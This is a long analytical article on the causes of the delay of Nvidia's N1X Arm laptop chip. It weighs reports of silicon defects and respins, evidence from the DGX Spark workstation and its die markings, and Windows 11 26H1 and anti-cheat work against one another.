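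Avoiding deep sleep would hurt a laptop even more. A 70-watt-hour battery lasts 14 hours if the whole machine draws an average of 5 watts in light use, but only 7 hours at 10 watts. Few people would notice the extra 5 watts in a desktop.

In his article on the launch, Demerjian also wrote that the N1X used more power and performed worse than its targets, though the free part of the article gives no figures. Such workarounds could cause this, but so could targets that were too ambitious.

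### What a respin involves

TSMC builds a chip from the bottom up. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the many layers above them are metal wiring, finest at the bottom and thickest at the top. Each layer needs its own mask or masks, so the time a repair takes depends largely on which layers have to change.

The quickest repairs reroute wires in the upper metal layers. Designers often scatter spare, unconnected circuits across a chip so that they can correct a mistake this way. The chip company can also hold back some wafers that have their transistors but not their upper wiring. TSMC then needs only a few new masks and can finish those wafers instead of starting new ones.

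A change to the logic takes longer if there aren't enough spare circuits to make it. Engineers then have to add or move transistors, which changes the lower layers and usually much of the wiring above them. TSMC needs more new masks and has to start with blank wafers.

Tom's Hardware estimated that small changes to the upper metal layers take weeks or months, and that changes to the logic or the lower metal layers can take half a year or more. It gave three to six months as the typical range for a 4-nanometre processor, including the new tape-out, masks, test wafers and validation of the revised chip. Engineers have to repeat the full validation even after a small change, because a repair in one place can cause a fault in another.

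Nvidia's Blackwell chip for data centres may have needed the quicker kind of respin in 2024. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new Blackwell AI GPUs 'encountering major issues' which require redesign* relayed a rumour, reported by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that one of the chip's top metal layers needed a redesign. Fortune (2024), citing a report by The Information, put the delay at three months or more. heise online reported only that the GB10's display fault needed new masks, which either kind of respin would require.

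### A worked example

If Nvidia's engineers found the July fault in the middle of that month and it needed new silicon, they would have had a tested repair between mid-October 2025 and mid-January 2026, based on Tom's Hardware's range of three to six months. According to SemiAccurate, TSMC needs about five months to make a 3-nanometre chip, so chips in volume would have arrived between mid-March and mid-June 2026.

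The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware assumed a 4-nanometre chip, but both of this chip's dies are 3-nanometre parts. If a wafer takes five months, a respin that includes test wafers can take three months only if TSMC finishes held wafers or rushes the order. For a change to the logic, the test wafers alone could take most of five months. The last row of the table adds two to three months for design, masks and validation, an illustrative assumption rather than a reported figure.

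| Kind of respin | Time until the repair is tested | Repair tested | Chips in volume, five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, short end | 3 months | Mid-October 2025 | Mid-March 2026 |
| Tom's Hardware, long end | 6 months | Mid-January 2026 | Mid-June 2026 |
| Logic change at 3 nanometres, illustrative | 7 to 8 months | Mid-February to mid-March 2026 | Mid-July to mid-August 2026 |

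In every row the chips arrive before the first sales on 16 October 2026, although the last row leaves PC makers only two to three months for final trials and production. The real dates could be later than these ranges, because engineers need time to diagnose a fault before they can repair it, or earlier, if Nvidia ordered wafers in volume before it had finished testing.

A respin in the second half of 2025 would therefore fit a launch in 2026, but the calculation does not show that Nvidia did a respin. The dates would also fit if Nvidia had fixed the problem in firmware and Windows or the PC makers had then delayed the laptops.

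The October errors are harder to reconcile with the date of the first sales. If engineers had found them around 10 October and they had needed a respin, Tom's Hardware's range for respin times, plus five months of manufacture, would have given chips in volume between about 10 June and 10 September 2026. The later date is only five weeks before the first sales, leaving very little time to build and ship laptops. SemiAccurate's own forecast of volume production in June would have required the fastest respin in the range. More likely, the errors did not need new silicon, or Nvidia had known about them for some time before the article appeared.

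### Nvidia's "full production" statements

The best argument against serious defects is that Nvidia repeatedly said the chip, or the machine containing it, was in full production. Sources disagree about when Nvidia first said this. SemiAccurate dates the statement to Computex 2024, while Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia had publicly said full production started in June 2025.

The earliest such statement that clearly refers to this chip dates from 6 January 2025. About an hour and 52 minutes into his CES keynote, Huang described the work with MediaTek, then said "this little thing here is in full production", according to UniScribe's transcript. He expected the computer around May. Awesome Capital's *Top 3 takeaways from Nvidia's CES 2025 keynote* (2025), a repost of a Yahoo Finance article, has the same quotation. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA CES 2025 Keynote Live Coverage* (2025) also reported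 that the chip was in production and the computer was due in May.

SemiAccurate's count of 18 months of delay appears to start from a mistaken date. Huang did say "Blackwell is in production" at Computex 2024, but Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context* shows that he was holding a board for data centres. Caulfield's summary on Nvidia's blog, *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*, came closer to SemiAccurate's version. It gave the theme of the speech as "accelerated platforms are in full production" and included AI PCs and consumer devices. However, that phrase covered a range of products with Nvidia's RTX technology, and the GB10 was not announced until seven months later, so Huang was probably talking about other products.

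Notebookcheck may have meant the Computex keynote on 19 May 2025 and got the date slightly wrong. Huang had talked about the chip in January, but in the keynote he said that the finished workstation, the DGX Spark, was in full production and would be available "probably in a few weeks", according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*. *NVIDIA CEO Envisions AI Infrastructure Industry Worth ‘Trillions of Dollars’* (Caulfield, 2025), a summary of the speech on Nvidia's blog, repeats both points.

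Neither statement covered a Windows laptop. In the May keynote, Huang told the audience that Nvidia's small AI computers did not have to run Windows. "Full production" has no fixed technical meaning. A company can make a chip in volume while knowing of errata or preparing a new stepping. Reports of design flaws in the data-centre Blackwell chip appeared in August 2024, two months after Huang had called that chip "in production". The DGX Spark did not go on general sale until October 2025.

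If Nvidia really was making the GB10 in volume in January 2025, it must have thought the silicon good enough for a Linux workstation. It is therefore unlikely that the chip hardly worked at all, but it could still have had faults that mattered mainly in laptops or that Nvidia had not yet found.

### How much support the claims have

DigiTimes partly supported the reports of a defect. Before Computex 2025 it reported "unresolved integration issues with endpoint devices", according to 3DTested. These could have been faults in the chip, but could equally have been problems with main boards, firmware or drivers. In July, DigiTimes listed chip revisions among the causes of the delay, according to Tom's Hardware, but these were not necessarily repairs. Commercial Times described the N1X as a modified version of the GB10, according to TrendForce, so DigiTimes' sources may have meant planned changes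 for laptops.

The most specific support comes from heise online, which named the display controller and described its fault in August 2025, nine months before SemiAccurate mentioned that part in its free text. The two reports may not be independent, since SemiAccurate could have told its subscribers about the display controller in April, and heise online was citing SemiAccurate by May. But heise online did more than repeat the story, because it reported that the repair needed new masks, whereas SemiAccurate wrote that Nvidia had fixed the first big problem without a respin.

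Heise online and SemiAccurate could both be right if they meant different faults. The problem SemiAccurate reported in April 2025 could be the one in the CPU cores, which heise online's sources said engineers had solved without new masks. However, Demerjian's list from May 2026 puts the display controller first, before the dispute with Microsoft that he had also reported in April 2025. If the list is chronological, the display controller was the April problem, and one of the two outlets was wrong about how Nvidia repaired it.

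Other coverage adds little and sometimes introduces errors. Notebookcheck, for example, wrote that Nvidia had blamed TSMC as well as Microsoft for the April faults, but the free part of SemiAccurate's article mentions TSMC only as a company Nvidia had blamed for problems with older products.

A display fault in the early silicon is therefore fairly likely, and a respin to fix it is plausible. The evidence for the power-delivery problem and the faults reported in July and October 2025 is much weaker, because it comes almost entirely from SemiAccurate, whose free articles give no details that an outsider could check.

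In its launch report, heise online blamed errors in the chip's design for the DGX Spark's delay until autumn 2025, but the first Windows machines went on sale a year after that. If defects also caused the extra year's delay, they would have to be mainly the later ones, for which the evidence is weakest.

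## What the DGX Spark shows, since it uses the same silicon

The DGX Spark is a useful check on the reports of defects because it apparently has the same processor as the N1X laptops, and people outside Nvidia have bought it, tested it and taken it apart. Nvidia sold it a year before the first of those laptops. A basic fault in the silicon should have shown up in it, though a fault that matters only in a laptop might not have.

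### How close the two chips are

In September 2025, Huang said that the N1 would go into the DGX Spark. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1* concluded that the GB10 and the N1 were identical, but noted that Huang did not comment on Windows.

Once reviewers had laptops, they also concluded that the N1X and GB10 are the same silicon. In *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, ComputerBase's review of an Asus model, Timm wrote that the N1X was less new than it seemed because its architecture had first come out in 2025 as the GB10. Android Authority also treats N1X and GB10 as two names for one chip. HotHardware was more cautious at launch, calling the two "fundamentally similar" and describing the N1X as tuned for lower-power mobile use.

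Nvidia could have done that tuning by picking out the chips that run well at low voltage, setting lower power limits in the firmware, or changing the circuits. Only a change to the circuits would make the N1X different silicon, and none of these descriptions rules that out.

### The workstation's own delay

The DGX Spark went on sale five months after the May 2025 date Nvidia had promised. Some customers had held reservations since March, and the price had risen from $3,000 to $3,999 by launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*.

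The German site heise online became more certain about the cause over time, without giving new evidence. In October 2025 heise's *Mini-PCs* attributed the DGX Spark's five-month delay to problems with the GB10, but only "according to rumors". It added that the same problems, including some with display resolutions, were supposedly delaying the N1X even longer. By June 2026 heise online stated as fact that errors in the chip's design had delayed the DGX Spark, and it now linked the N1X's longer delay to trouble with Windows.

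Still, a chip fault more plausibly explains the workstation's five-month delay than the laptops' extra year. The DGX Spark runs Linux, so Windows could not have delayed it. It has no battery or built-in screen, and all the PC makers' versions use the same main board, so there were no separate laptop designs to wait for. The remaining possible causes are the chip, its firmware and Linux software, the board, and the supply of parts. Nvidia has not said which was responsible.

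### Whether the October 2025 sale was real

The comparison works only if Nvidia was actually selling the machine in October 2025, which SemiAccurate disputed five days before sales began. It accused Nvidia of sending a few units to the press to pass them off as production. Every count it had heard was below 100 units for all manufacturers combined. Reviewers had reportedly been asked to return the machines after 15 October.

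Buyers' accounts contradict the idea that almost no machines existed. In *DGX Spark Release Updates?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one customer of the American retailer Micro Center reported plenty of stock and a limit of one per household. Another had queued with about 25 people at a shop in Virginia. Supply was still limited. One poster's local shop sold out the same day, and Notebookcheck found MSI's version out of stock. Earlier in the thread, a customer with a reservation number in the 14,000s had been invited to buy, while one with a number around 3,000 was still waiting.

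Nvidia's accounts are stronger evidence. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress reported record revenue of $760 million for professional visualization, the business that includes the DGX Spark, and said the machine had driven the growth. Nvidia put the increase at 26% over the previous quarter, which works out at about $157 million. Ninety-nine machines at $3,999 would have brought in about $400,000, or about 0.25% of that increase. The number sold can't be calculated from these figures because Nvidia also supplies other makers, but dozens of machines could not have driven growth on this scale.

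SemiAccurate may have been right about the number of review units, but it was wrong to conclude that Nvidia was faking production of the DGX Spark. Nvidia was selling the Spark as a Linux machine, so those sales are not evidence for or against SemiAccurate's separate claim that the devices could not run Windows stably.

### What a Linux workstation leaves untested

By late 2025 the silicon could do demanding work. Geerling reports in *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points* that he ran Windows games on Dell's GB10 machine under Linux, using software that translates x86 programs for Arm. *Cyberpunk 2077* reached 100 frames per second at 1080p with low settings, and he saw no stuttering. Such a game makes heavy use of the processor cores, the graphics processor, the shared memory and the link between the dies, so none of them can have been badly broken.

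Something other than a generally unusable chip must therefore account for the next twelve months. It could be work that only a Windows laptop needs, a revision of the silicon for laptops, or a commercial decision to wait. The two kinds of machine make quite different demands:

| | DGX Spark | N1X laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Power source | Mains, through a 240-watt adapter | Battery or mains |
| Rated power of the chip | 140 watts | 45 to 80 watts |
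| Sleep | Optional; the owner can leave it running | Needed whenever the lid closes |
| Screen | Optional, over HDMI or USB-C | Built-in panel, often with an external monitor as well |
| Operating system | DGX OS, based on Ubuntu Linux | Windows 11 on Arm |
| Main board | One design shared by all makers | Designed by each PC maker |

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review The GB10 Machine is so Freaking Cool* measured the DGX Spark's idle power draw at 40 to 45 watts. At that rate, a 70-watt-hour laptop battery would last a little over an hour and a half.

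Much of that power had little to do with the chip's basic design, however. The workstation contains a fast network adapter for linking several machines. According to Nvidia's *DGX Spark Release Notes* (2026), an update in January 2026 saved up to 18 watts by switching the adapter off when nothing was connected. Saving the full 18 watts would leave 22 to 27 watts, at which the same battery would last about three hours. ServeTheHome also saw the graphics processor's idle power fall from 13 watts to 4 after an update. Software could evidently remove much of the waste, but a laptop still needed to use much less power.

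Nvidia and the PC makers eventually closed the gap. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, called the battery life "decent" the day before the laptops went on sale. A year of work on firmware and drivers could explain that result, but so could a new version of the chip.

Sleep is harder to judge from a workstation. In *Configure DGX so it does not go into power standby mode*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, eduard.inggs complained that a DGX Spark kept suspending itself. Another user traced this to the Linux login screen, which by default suspends the machine after about 20 minutes without a user. That explanation involves no fault in the chip, but it is little evidence of whether an N1X laptop could sleep and wake reliably under Windows, which manages power through different software.

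### The HDMI faults

The DGX Spark's display problems are the closest match to the reported N1X defects. The HDMI port on ServeTheHome's early sample produced a garbled picture on LG screens set to 1440p, and ultrawide monitors did not work at all. The reviewers got a normal picture on an old 4K monitor at 60 Hz.

This resembles heise online's report that the display controller in the first stepping could output only one resolution. Such a pattern could come from a fault in the controller's circuits, or from a driver that misreads what a monitor supports or sends the wrong timing for some resolutions.

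Nvidia's later updates suggest that the display problem was in software. The release notes list better compatibility with monitors in November 2025, and improvements for televisions, multiple monitors, and non-native resolutions and refresh rates in January 2026. Nvidia delivered these fixes to machines already sold, without changing the chip. If the January update fixed the fault ServeTheHome saw, the cause was either a mistake in the drivers or firmware, or a flaw in the chip that software could work around. The update probably did fix it, but the notes don't mention LG screens or 1440p, so this is unproven.

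Other owners' display problems, not all of them over HDMI, had a variety of causes:

- hj.song, in *HDMI port errors and abnormal monitor output*, compared two DGX Sparks with the same monitor and cable. One gave a distorted picture over HDMI and the other worked. Updates did not help, and Nvidia handled the case as a return. A design error should affect both machines, so this was probably a defect in one unit.
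- In *DGX Spark Monitor goes black, won't 'wake up'*, the logs suggested that an older Acer monitor was reporting itself as disconnected when it went to sleep. A new monitor solved the problem. Nvidia's *Maintenance and Troubleshooting* lists HDMI displays that fail to wake from deep sleep as a known issue.
- A user in *DGX Spark - Need resize root partition* found that two displays, at least one of them connected over USB-C, worked under Nvidia's system but not under another version of Linux. After updates, a display worked there at full resolution, which points to missing software support.

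HDMI problems are also an imperfect guide to how a laptop's own screen would work, because laptop panels normally use embedded DisplayPort. This is closely related to the DisplayPort signal that the DGX Spark sends over USB-C. hj.song's faulty machine gave a normal picture through its USB-C port, and Nvidia's *DGX Spark / GB10 FAQ* recommends USB-C connections rather than HDMI. USB-C therefore seems to have caused less trouble than HDMI, at least under Nvidia's own system.

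ServeTheHome's findings are thus weak evidence that the display controller was defective, and better evidence that Nvidia's display software for this chip was unfinished in October 2025. Nvidia did not fix instability when users plugged in displays until July 2026, or a cause of black screens until that October. These were Linux updates, but similar faults in Windows would frustrate laptop users who connect a monitor every day.

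### What the die markings can show

If Nvidia changed the silicon, the revision code on the dies may show it. Chip designers usually include this code in the layout, along with a part number. By common convention, a new letter means a major revision that changes the transistors, and a new number means a smaller one that changes only the wiring. Nvidia normally starts at A1, sometimes written A01.

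TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) found "T254G-A01" and the year 2024 on the graphics die. If Nvidia followed its usual numbering, "A01" means the DGX Spark went on sale with the first version of that die. This would fit the reports that place the trouble in the display controller, which is on MediaTek's die.

MediaTek's die is harder to interpret. Besides the date of 28 August 2024, it carries the code "AHJ11488B", according to TechInsights' *Technical Report* (2026). MediaTek has published no key to such codes, and the final B may or may not indicate a second version. There are two plausible readings:

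- **The date belongs to the first version.** With the five months that SemiAccurate allows for manufacture, ordinary production wafers would have been ready around the end of January 2025, shortly after Huang said the chip was in full production. Any respin would have come later. A complete redesign of the die should then have produced a later date, but a small wiring change could have left the old one in place if the date is on a layer that stayed the same.
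- **The date belongs to a corrected version.** In that case MediaTek had finished the correction more than four months before Nvidia announced the machine. Heise online could be right that the first stepping needed new masks, but that respin would not explain why the DGX Spark missed May 2025, because Nvidia set the May date afterwards.

Either way, the markings make it unlikely that either die in the DGX Spark's chip was completely redesigned during 2025. A smaller fix is still possible, and the markings cannot show what Nvidia did for the laptops after October 2025.

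A teardown of an RTX Spark laptop could show whether the silicon changed, but no published teardown appears to give the die markings. A graphics die marked A02 or B01, or a MediaTek die with a 2025 date, would be good evidence of new silicon. It would not prove that Nvidia had been repairing a defect, because the company could have planned a lower-power version from the start. Unchanged markings on both dies would be evidence against a respin, though they would not rule out a small wiring change. They would also mean that the laptops reached buyers in October 2026 with a chip whose layout was essentially two years old, and that most of the final year was spent on work other than redesigning it.

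## The work needed to run Windows on the chip

If Nvidia did not spend the final year redesigning the chip, the most likely cause of the delay is software. Nvidia supplied the version of Linux that runs on the DGX Spark, but only Microsoft could change Windows, and several reporters blamed Windows for at least part of the delay.

### What Windows needs from a new Arm chip

Windows relies on hardware tables in the firmware to find devices and to tell fast processor cores from power-saving ones. A mistake in these tables can keep Windows from finding a device or make it treat all 20 cores as identical.

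Each device then needs a driver. Nvidia already had graphics drivers for Windows on x86 and for Linux on Arm, but it had to produce one for Windows on Arm. The display complicated this further, because the graphics processor is on Nvidia's die and the display outputs are on MediaTek's.

Sleep depends on every driver. When the owner closes the lid, a modern Windows laptop usually stays on in a very low-power state so that it can wake quickly. The chip can reach its lowest power level only when every part of it is idle, so one driver that keeps its device awake can drain the battery overnight.

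The scheduler is the part of Windows that decides which core runs which task. Running a light task on a fast core wastes power, while running a game's main task on a slow core makes the game stutter. For the N1X, Microsoft added a feature called workload profile scheduling and tuned it for the chip's 20 cores, according to its *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026). Microsoft also worked with Nvidia to support the chip in its Power and Thermal Framework, which standardises how Windows PCs manage power and heat.

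Microsoft also had to change how Windows manages memory, because the N1X's processor cores and graphics processor share it. Windows limits how much system memory a graphics processor can use, and Microsoft raised that limit so that the N1X could load larger AI models. It was also changing the size of pages, the blocks in which Windows allocates memory. A 64 GB AI model takes up about 16.8 million pages of 4 KB but only 32,768 pages of 2 MB, so the chip has far fewer addresses to look up when pages are larger.

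According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft optimized Windows 11 with Workload Profile Scheduling* (2026), Microsoft had to rewrite fundamental parts of the scheduler and memory management. Microsoft's own post, however, describes additions and tuning, which could have been much less work.

### One x86 game, from launch to screen

A game written for x86 processors uses almost all of this software, so it is a good way to see where an N1X laptop could fail.

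| Step | What has to work | Who supplies it | Likely result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game starts | Prism, which translates its x86 instructions | Microsoft | A crash or an error message |
| Protection software checks the PC | Anti-cheat and copy protection that work on Arm | The game's publisher and its suppliers | The game closes or blocks online play |
| The processor prepares a frame | The scheduler and the translated code | Microsoft, with core data from the firmware | Stuttering |
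| The graphics processor draws it | DirectX, Windows' graphics system, and the graphics driver | Microsoft and Nvidia | Missing objects or a crash |
| The picture reaches the screen | The display controller and its driver | Nvidia and MediaTek | A black screen or the wrong resolution |
| The game runs for an hour | Power and temperature control | Microsoft, Nvidia and the PC maker | A falling frame rate or loud fans |

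Prism can fail at the first step if a game uses instructions it does not support. Many newer games use AVX and AVX2, x86 instructions that apply one calculation to several numbers at once. Prism had gained support for both by January 2026. That month, Microsoft's *Xbox app is now available on Arm-based Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reported that more than 85% of the games in Game Pass, the company's subscription library, were compatible with Arm PCs.

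A subtler problem arises when a game uses several cores. On x86 processors, if one core writes two values to memory, the other cores see them appear in that order. Arm processors don't guarantee this unless the program uses instructions that enforce it. An x86 game may depend on the order even if its programmers never thought about it. An emulator can insert extra instructions to enforce the order, which slows the game down, or use special hardware if the chip has any. Mistakes in enforcing the order can cause rare crashes that are hard to reproduce.

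In PC Gamer's *Developers are creating Arm game ports*, Nvidia representative Aevermann said the company designed the chip knowing how Prism works. That could include hardware support for memory ordering, but it could equally mean more general choices, such as cache size.

Translation slows a game most when the CPU, rather than the graphics processor, limits the frame rate. At 60 frames per second, each frame has to be ready in 16.7 milliseconds. Suppose the graphics processor needs 16 milliseconds per frame and the CPU cores, working in parallel with it, need 8. If translation makes the cores' work take 50% longer (an illustrative figure), they need 12 milliseconds and the frame rate doesn't change. In a strategy game that already keeps the cores busy for 14 milliseconds, the same slowdown raises that to 21 milliseconds, and the frame rate falls to about 48 frames per second. Aevermann likewise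 expected little effect in games limited by the graphics processor.

Prism does not have to translate the kernel part of the graphics driver, which is native Arm code, or the graphics processor's own instructions, which the driver prepares. But another part of the driver runs inside the game's process, so Nvidia also had to make that part work with translated programs.

### Anti-cheat software

A game can run perfectly under Prism but still be unplayable because its anti-cheat program doesn't work. Cheating programs often read or change a game's memory, for example to reveal where opponents are hiding. Many anti-cheat programs check for this from the kernel, where they can monitor other programs. Prism can't emulate code running in the kernel, so the anti-cheat company has to write an Arm version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says RTX Spark chip will support all major anti-cheat and DRM* gives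 the same reason for problems with copy protection: emulation does not provide access to low-level parts of the operating system.

Some anti-cheat software supported Arm PCs before Nvidia's launch. By January 2026, Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat did, and TechSpot's *Windows on Arm gets native Xbox app* reported support from Tencent and Roblox as well, with Electronic Arts (EA) among the companies still without it. Windows Latest's *Windows Arm race* (2026) overlooks this progress when it describes many companies' kernel-level anti-cheat as not working on the platform "since the beginning".

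Large gaps in game support remained. Nvidia told PC Gamer, in *Nvidia's working with all the anti-cheat vendors*, that native Arm anti-cheat was "one of the biggest challenges". 91mobiles' *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark made me believe in ARM gaming* reported that *Fortnite* was playable at a demonstration around the June launch, but *Valorant* was not, because Riot's anti-cheat program, Vanguard, did not yet support Windows on Arm. Riot had confirmed that *Valorant* was coming. In August, Nvidia added EA, Embark and Ubisoft to the publishers bringing games to the chip. Gizmodo's *I Hate to Say It, but Nvidia's Doing a Huge Thing* reported that EA was also due to bring its Javelin anti-cheat program to Arm, but that most games in a typical Steam library would still need emulation.

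Anti-cheat probably did not delay the laptops by itself, since PC makers had been selling Qualcomm-based laptops since 2024 that could not run many of these games. Anti-cheat support mattered more to Nvidia than to Qualcomm because Nvidia's reputation among PC buyers comes largely from gaming. The publishers may have finished the work only in 2026 because it was difficult, or because they were waiting for Nvidia to set a firm launch date.

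### DigiTimes' account of July 2025

The best-known report blaming Windows is Chen and Wang's *Nvidia and MediaTek delay AI PC launch to 2026*, published by DigiTimes in July 2025. It cites supply-chain sources who attributed the postponement to delays in Microsoft's operating system roadmap, continuing chip revisions at Nvidia, and weakening demand for notebooks.

According to Tom's Hardware, DigiTimes also reported that Nvidia and MediaTek now planned to start with machines for businesses and turn to consumers later. Dell, HP, Lenovo, Asus, MSI and the contract manufacturer Compal were preparing notebooks and desktops.

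DigiTimes did not say how much each of the three causes contributed to the delay, and later coverage made some of them sound more definite. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s not the only reason NVIDIA’s Arm chips are delayed* changed DigiTimes' "chip revisions" to a "required redesign". The article also put part of the blame on Windows, in both its headline and its text, but its only evidence for this was DigiTimes' report.

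The reports did not make clear which version of Windows was late. PC Gamer's *The reason Nvidia's upcoming Arm CPU is delayed* quoted the phrase "next-generation operating system", which Tom's Guide suggested might be Windows 12. According to TrendForce, Commercial Times listed the slow development of a new Windows on Arm system first among its three reasons for the delay. Windows 12 had not appeared by the time Nvidia announced the chip, so the sources were more likely describing what became Windows 11 version 26H1, which Microsoft had not announced when the reports were published.

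### Windows 11 version 26H1

Microsoft released the first test build of version 26H1, numbered 28000, in early November 2025. It said the version "only includes platform changes to support specific silicon", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Releases First Windows 11 26H1 Build for Canary Testers*. Microsoft did not name the chips. Windows Latest guessed in *Windows 11 26H1 update* (2025) that they were Qualcomm's next Snapdragon and possibly the N1X. Version 26H1 uses a new platform, which Microsoft code-named Bromine, instead of the Germanium platform used by versions 24H2 and 25H2.

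Microsoft officially released Windows 11 26H1 on 10 February 2026. In a support note, Microsoft (2026) described it as having the same features as 25H2 but a different Windows core. It was available only on new devices, not as an update for existing PCs. The first devices would use Snapdragon X2 chips and go on sale in the first quarter. Microsoft's processor list included only three families, all Snapdragon X2, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft details Windows 11 26H1 support cycle, CPU requirements* (2026).

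Microsoft left room for chips other than the Snapdragon X2 in Windows 11 26H1. In *What to know about Windows 11, version 26H1*, a Microsoft staff account (AriaUpdated, 2026) wrote that Snapdragon X2 devices would come with this version "at this time". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 26H1 will be for Arm devices only* still treated support for the N1X as a rumour.

Later evidence makes it very likely that the N1X needed 26H1:

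- Windows Central had reported before the release that the platform changes the N1X needed were part of Bromine.
- A Windows update described in Microsoft's *KB5083464* installs an Nvidia component for running AI models and requires 26H1. Snapdragon X2 laptops would have no obvious use for it. It is only a hint, because testers could also install 26H1 on x86 PCs, some of which have Nvidia graphics cards.
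- On 9 June 2026, Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft launches new Beta Channel for Windows 11 version 26H1 devices*, listed the RTX Spark alongside the Snapdragon X2 as a chip whose devices the new test channel served.

If so, Windows can explain why the N1X missed autumn 2025. Microsoft finalised the platform only in November and released it for new devices only in February 2026, so laptops that depended on it could hardly have gone on sale in September or October 2025. DigiTimes had reported the new target of the first quarter of 2026 about seven months before the release, which suggests its sources knew something about Microsoft's schedule.

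The match does not prove that Nvidia was waiting for Microsoft. Microsoft may have timed 26H1 for Qualcomm's chip, or finished it in November because neither chip company needed it sooner. The first Snapdragon X laptops needed the Germanium platform, so Microsoft launched it with them in June 2024, months before other PCs received it. Microsoft might have done the same for Nvidia in 2025 if the N1X had been ready.

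Version 26H1 was also a poor fit for the plan to sell to businesses first. AriaUpdated recommended that companies keep deploying 24H2 and 25H2. Version 26H1 did not support hotpatching, which installs some security updates without a restart. It also could not update to the next annual release, and Microsoft's *Announcing new builds for 19 June 2026 26H2 for Experimental* (2026) confirmed that 26H1 devices would have to wait for a later version. An IT department that bought N1X laptops would have had to manage them separately from its other PCs.

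### What remained after February 2026

Laptops with Qualcomm chips ran 26H1 well before the N1X went on sale. When Nvidia announced the N1X, heise online noted that every notebook sold with a Snapdragon X2 already used 26H1. The parts of Windows on Arm that both companies' chips use, including the kernel and the basic version of Prism, were therefore good enough to sell. Problems with them do not easily explain the eight months between the release of 26H1 and the first N1X laptops.

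Testing on the Snapdragon laptops could not cover Nvidia's graphics driver, MediaTek's display hardware or the N1X's power management, and Qualcomm's chip has a different mix of cores. Much of the scheduling, memory and power work that Microsoft described on 31 May 2026 concerned the N1X specifically. Microsoft wrote then, more than four months before the first sales, that it had implemented the new scheduling but was still improving how Windows manages page sizes in shared memory.

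Some of the work wasn't specific to Nvidia's chip. Windows Latest reported that the scheduling changes would also help other processors. Application support grew across the whole platform as well. Microsoft's *Expanding the Windows on Arm app ecosystem across key workloads* (2026) counted more than 7,000 verified apps and games that August. This growth helped both Nvidia and Qualcomm, whose chips were already in laptops on sale.

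A leak from February 2026 also suggests problems specific to the N1X. According to Notebookcheck, the channel Moore's Law Is Dead said the chip was not ready and had many bugs and software problems, and claimed that neither Microsoft nor Nvidia was showing much urgency. Notebookcheck thought the many N1X laptops that had surfaced online without going on sale supported the software claim, but delays to the chip itself or a decision to wait could also explain why they weren't on sale.

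The leak came eight days before Microsoft officially released 26H1, when software problems would have been unsurprising. The report does not identify a driver or a part of Windows that failed. The claim about urgency is harder to test. Microsoft had a reason to make the chip work because it was planning its own N1X laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra. But it could have put the Snapdragon X2 first because Qualcomm's laptops were due sooner.

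### Huang's explanation

Huang gave Nvidia's fullest public account of the work after his Computex keynote in June 2026, while answering a question about a handheld gaming PC, not about the delay. He said the chip had taken "three years working with Microsoft and two and a half years working with MediaTek" and hundreds of people, according to PC Gamer's *CEO Jensen Huang says Nvidia is too busy with the 'gigantic project'*. He said it was hard to prove that existing x86 applications worked well and to get working anti-cheat software for games.

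Those figures imply that Nvidia began working with Microsoft in mid-2023 and with MediaTek around the end of that year. This roughly fits Reuters' October 2023 report that Nvidia had begun designing an Arm chip for Windows. Microsoft wrote that it and Nvidia had worked with app developers over the previous two years, so that work probably began around mid-2024.

Huang did not say how long Nvidia had expected the work with Microsoft to take, so the three years it took do not show that the project was late. The work would have taken more than two years even if the laptops had gone on sale in autumn 2025. Huang described software as the main difficulty and did not mention any faults in the chip. But a chief executive launching a product has little reason to bring up its defects, so the omission is weak evidence that there were none.

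### The dispute over blame

SemiAccurate accused Nvidia of blaming Microsoft for faults in Nvidia's own chip. The free portion of *More woes for that upcoming Nvidia chip* (Demerjian, 2025) refers to "more false blaming of Microsoft from Nvidia". In July 2025, Demerjian wrote that Nvidia was still publicly blaming Microsoft for another delay.

The free articles do not quote Nvidia blaming Microsoft, and Huang's remarks in June 2026 presented Microsoft as a partner. Demerjian may have meant what Nvidia was telling PC makers. His sources could know that Nvidia had blamed Microsoft and that the chip had a fault, but Windows could also have been late.

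In October 2025, SemiAccurate wrote that a "Microsoft forced delay" had given Nvidia time and "plausible deniability". On that account, Microsoft did cause a delay, and Nvidia used it to hide problems with the chip. If both Windows and the chip were late, the later of the two would set the launch date. For example, if Windows was due in February and a corrected chip in April, finishing Windows sooner would not have brought the laptops forward.

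The same SemiAccurate article, published on 10 October 2025, claimed that the devices could not run Windows stably. Microsoft had not yet finalised the platform that the N1X apparently needed. Even a faultless chip might have been unstable on the Windows builds available then, which weakens the claim as evidence of a broken chip.

DigiTimes' evidence has a different weakness, which is that its supply-chain sources would have heard the reasons for a delay from Nvidia or MediaTek. If Nvidia was unfairly blaming Microsoft, those sources could have repeated the excuse in good faith. But DigiTimes' list of causes included Nvidia's own chip revisions, which a company trying to shift the blame would probably have left out. Microsoft's later documents also support the report. They confirm that Microsoft was preparing a separate version of Windows for new chips, on a schedule that fits the new date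 DigiTimes reported.

In June 2026, heise online cited unnamed reports that Windows still had significant problems, and wrote that these explained the long delay. It also thought technical problems were probably one reason Microsoft had separated 26H1 from the rest of Windows development. Support for new chips is a simpler explanation, since Microsoft had done much the same for the Snapdragon X in 2024. Heise online's informal conversations with PC makers are more useful. The makers said they hoped to start sales before the end of the year, and some named September or October. They could have had many reasons for this timing, but it shows that the wait for Nvidia's announcement was not the only thing delaying the laptops.

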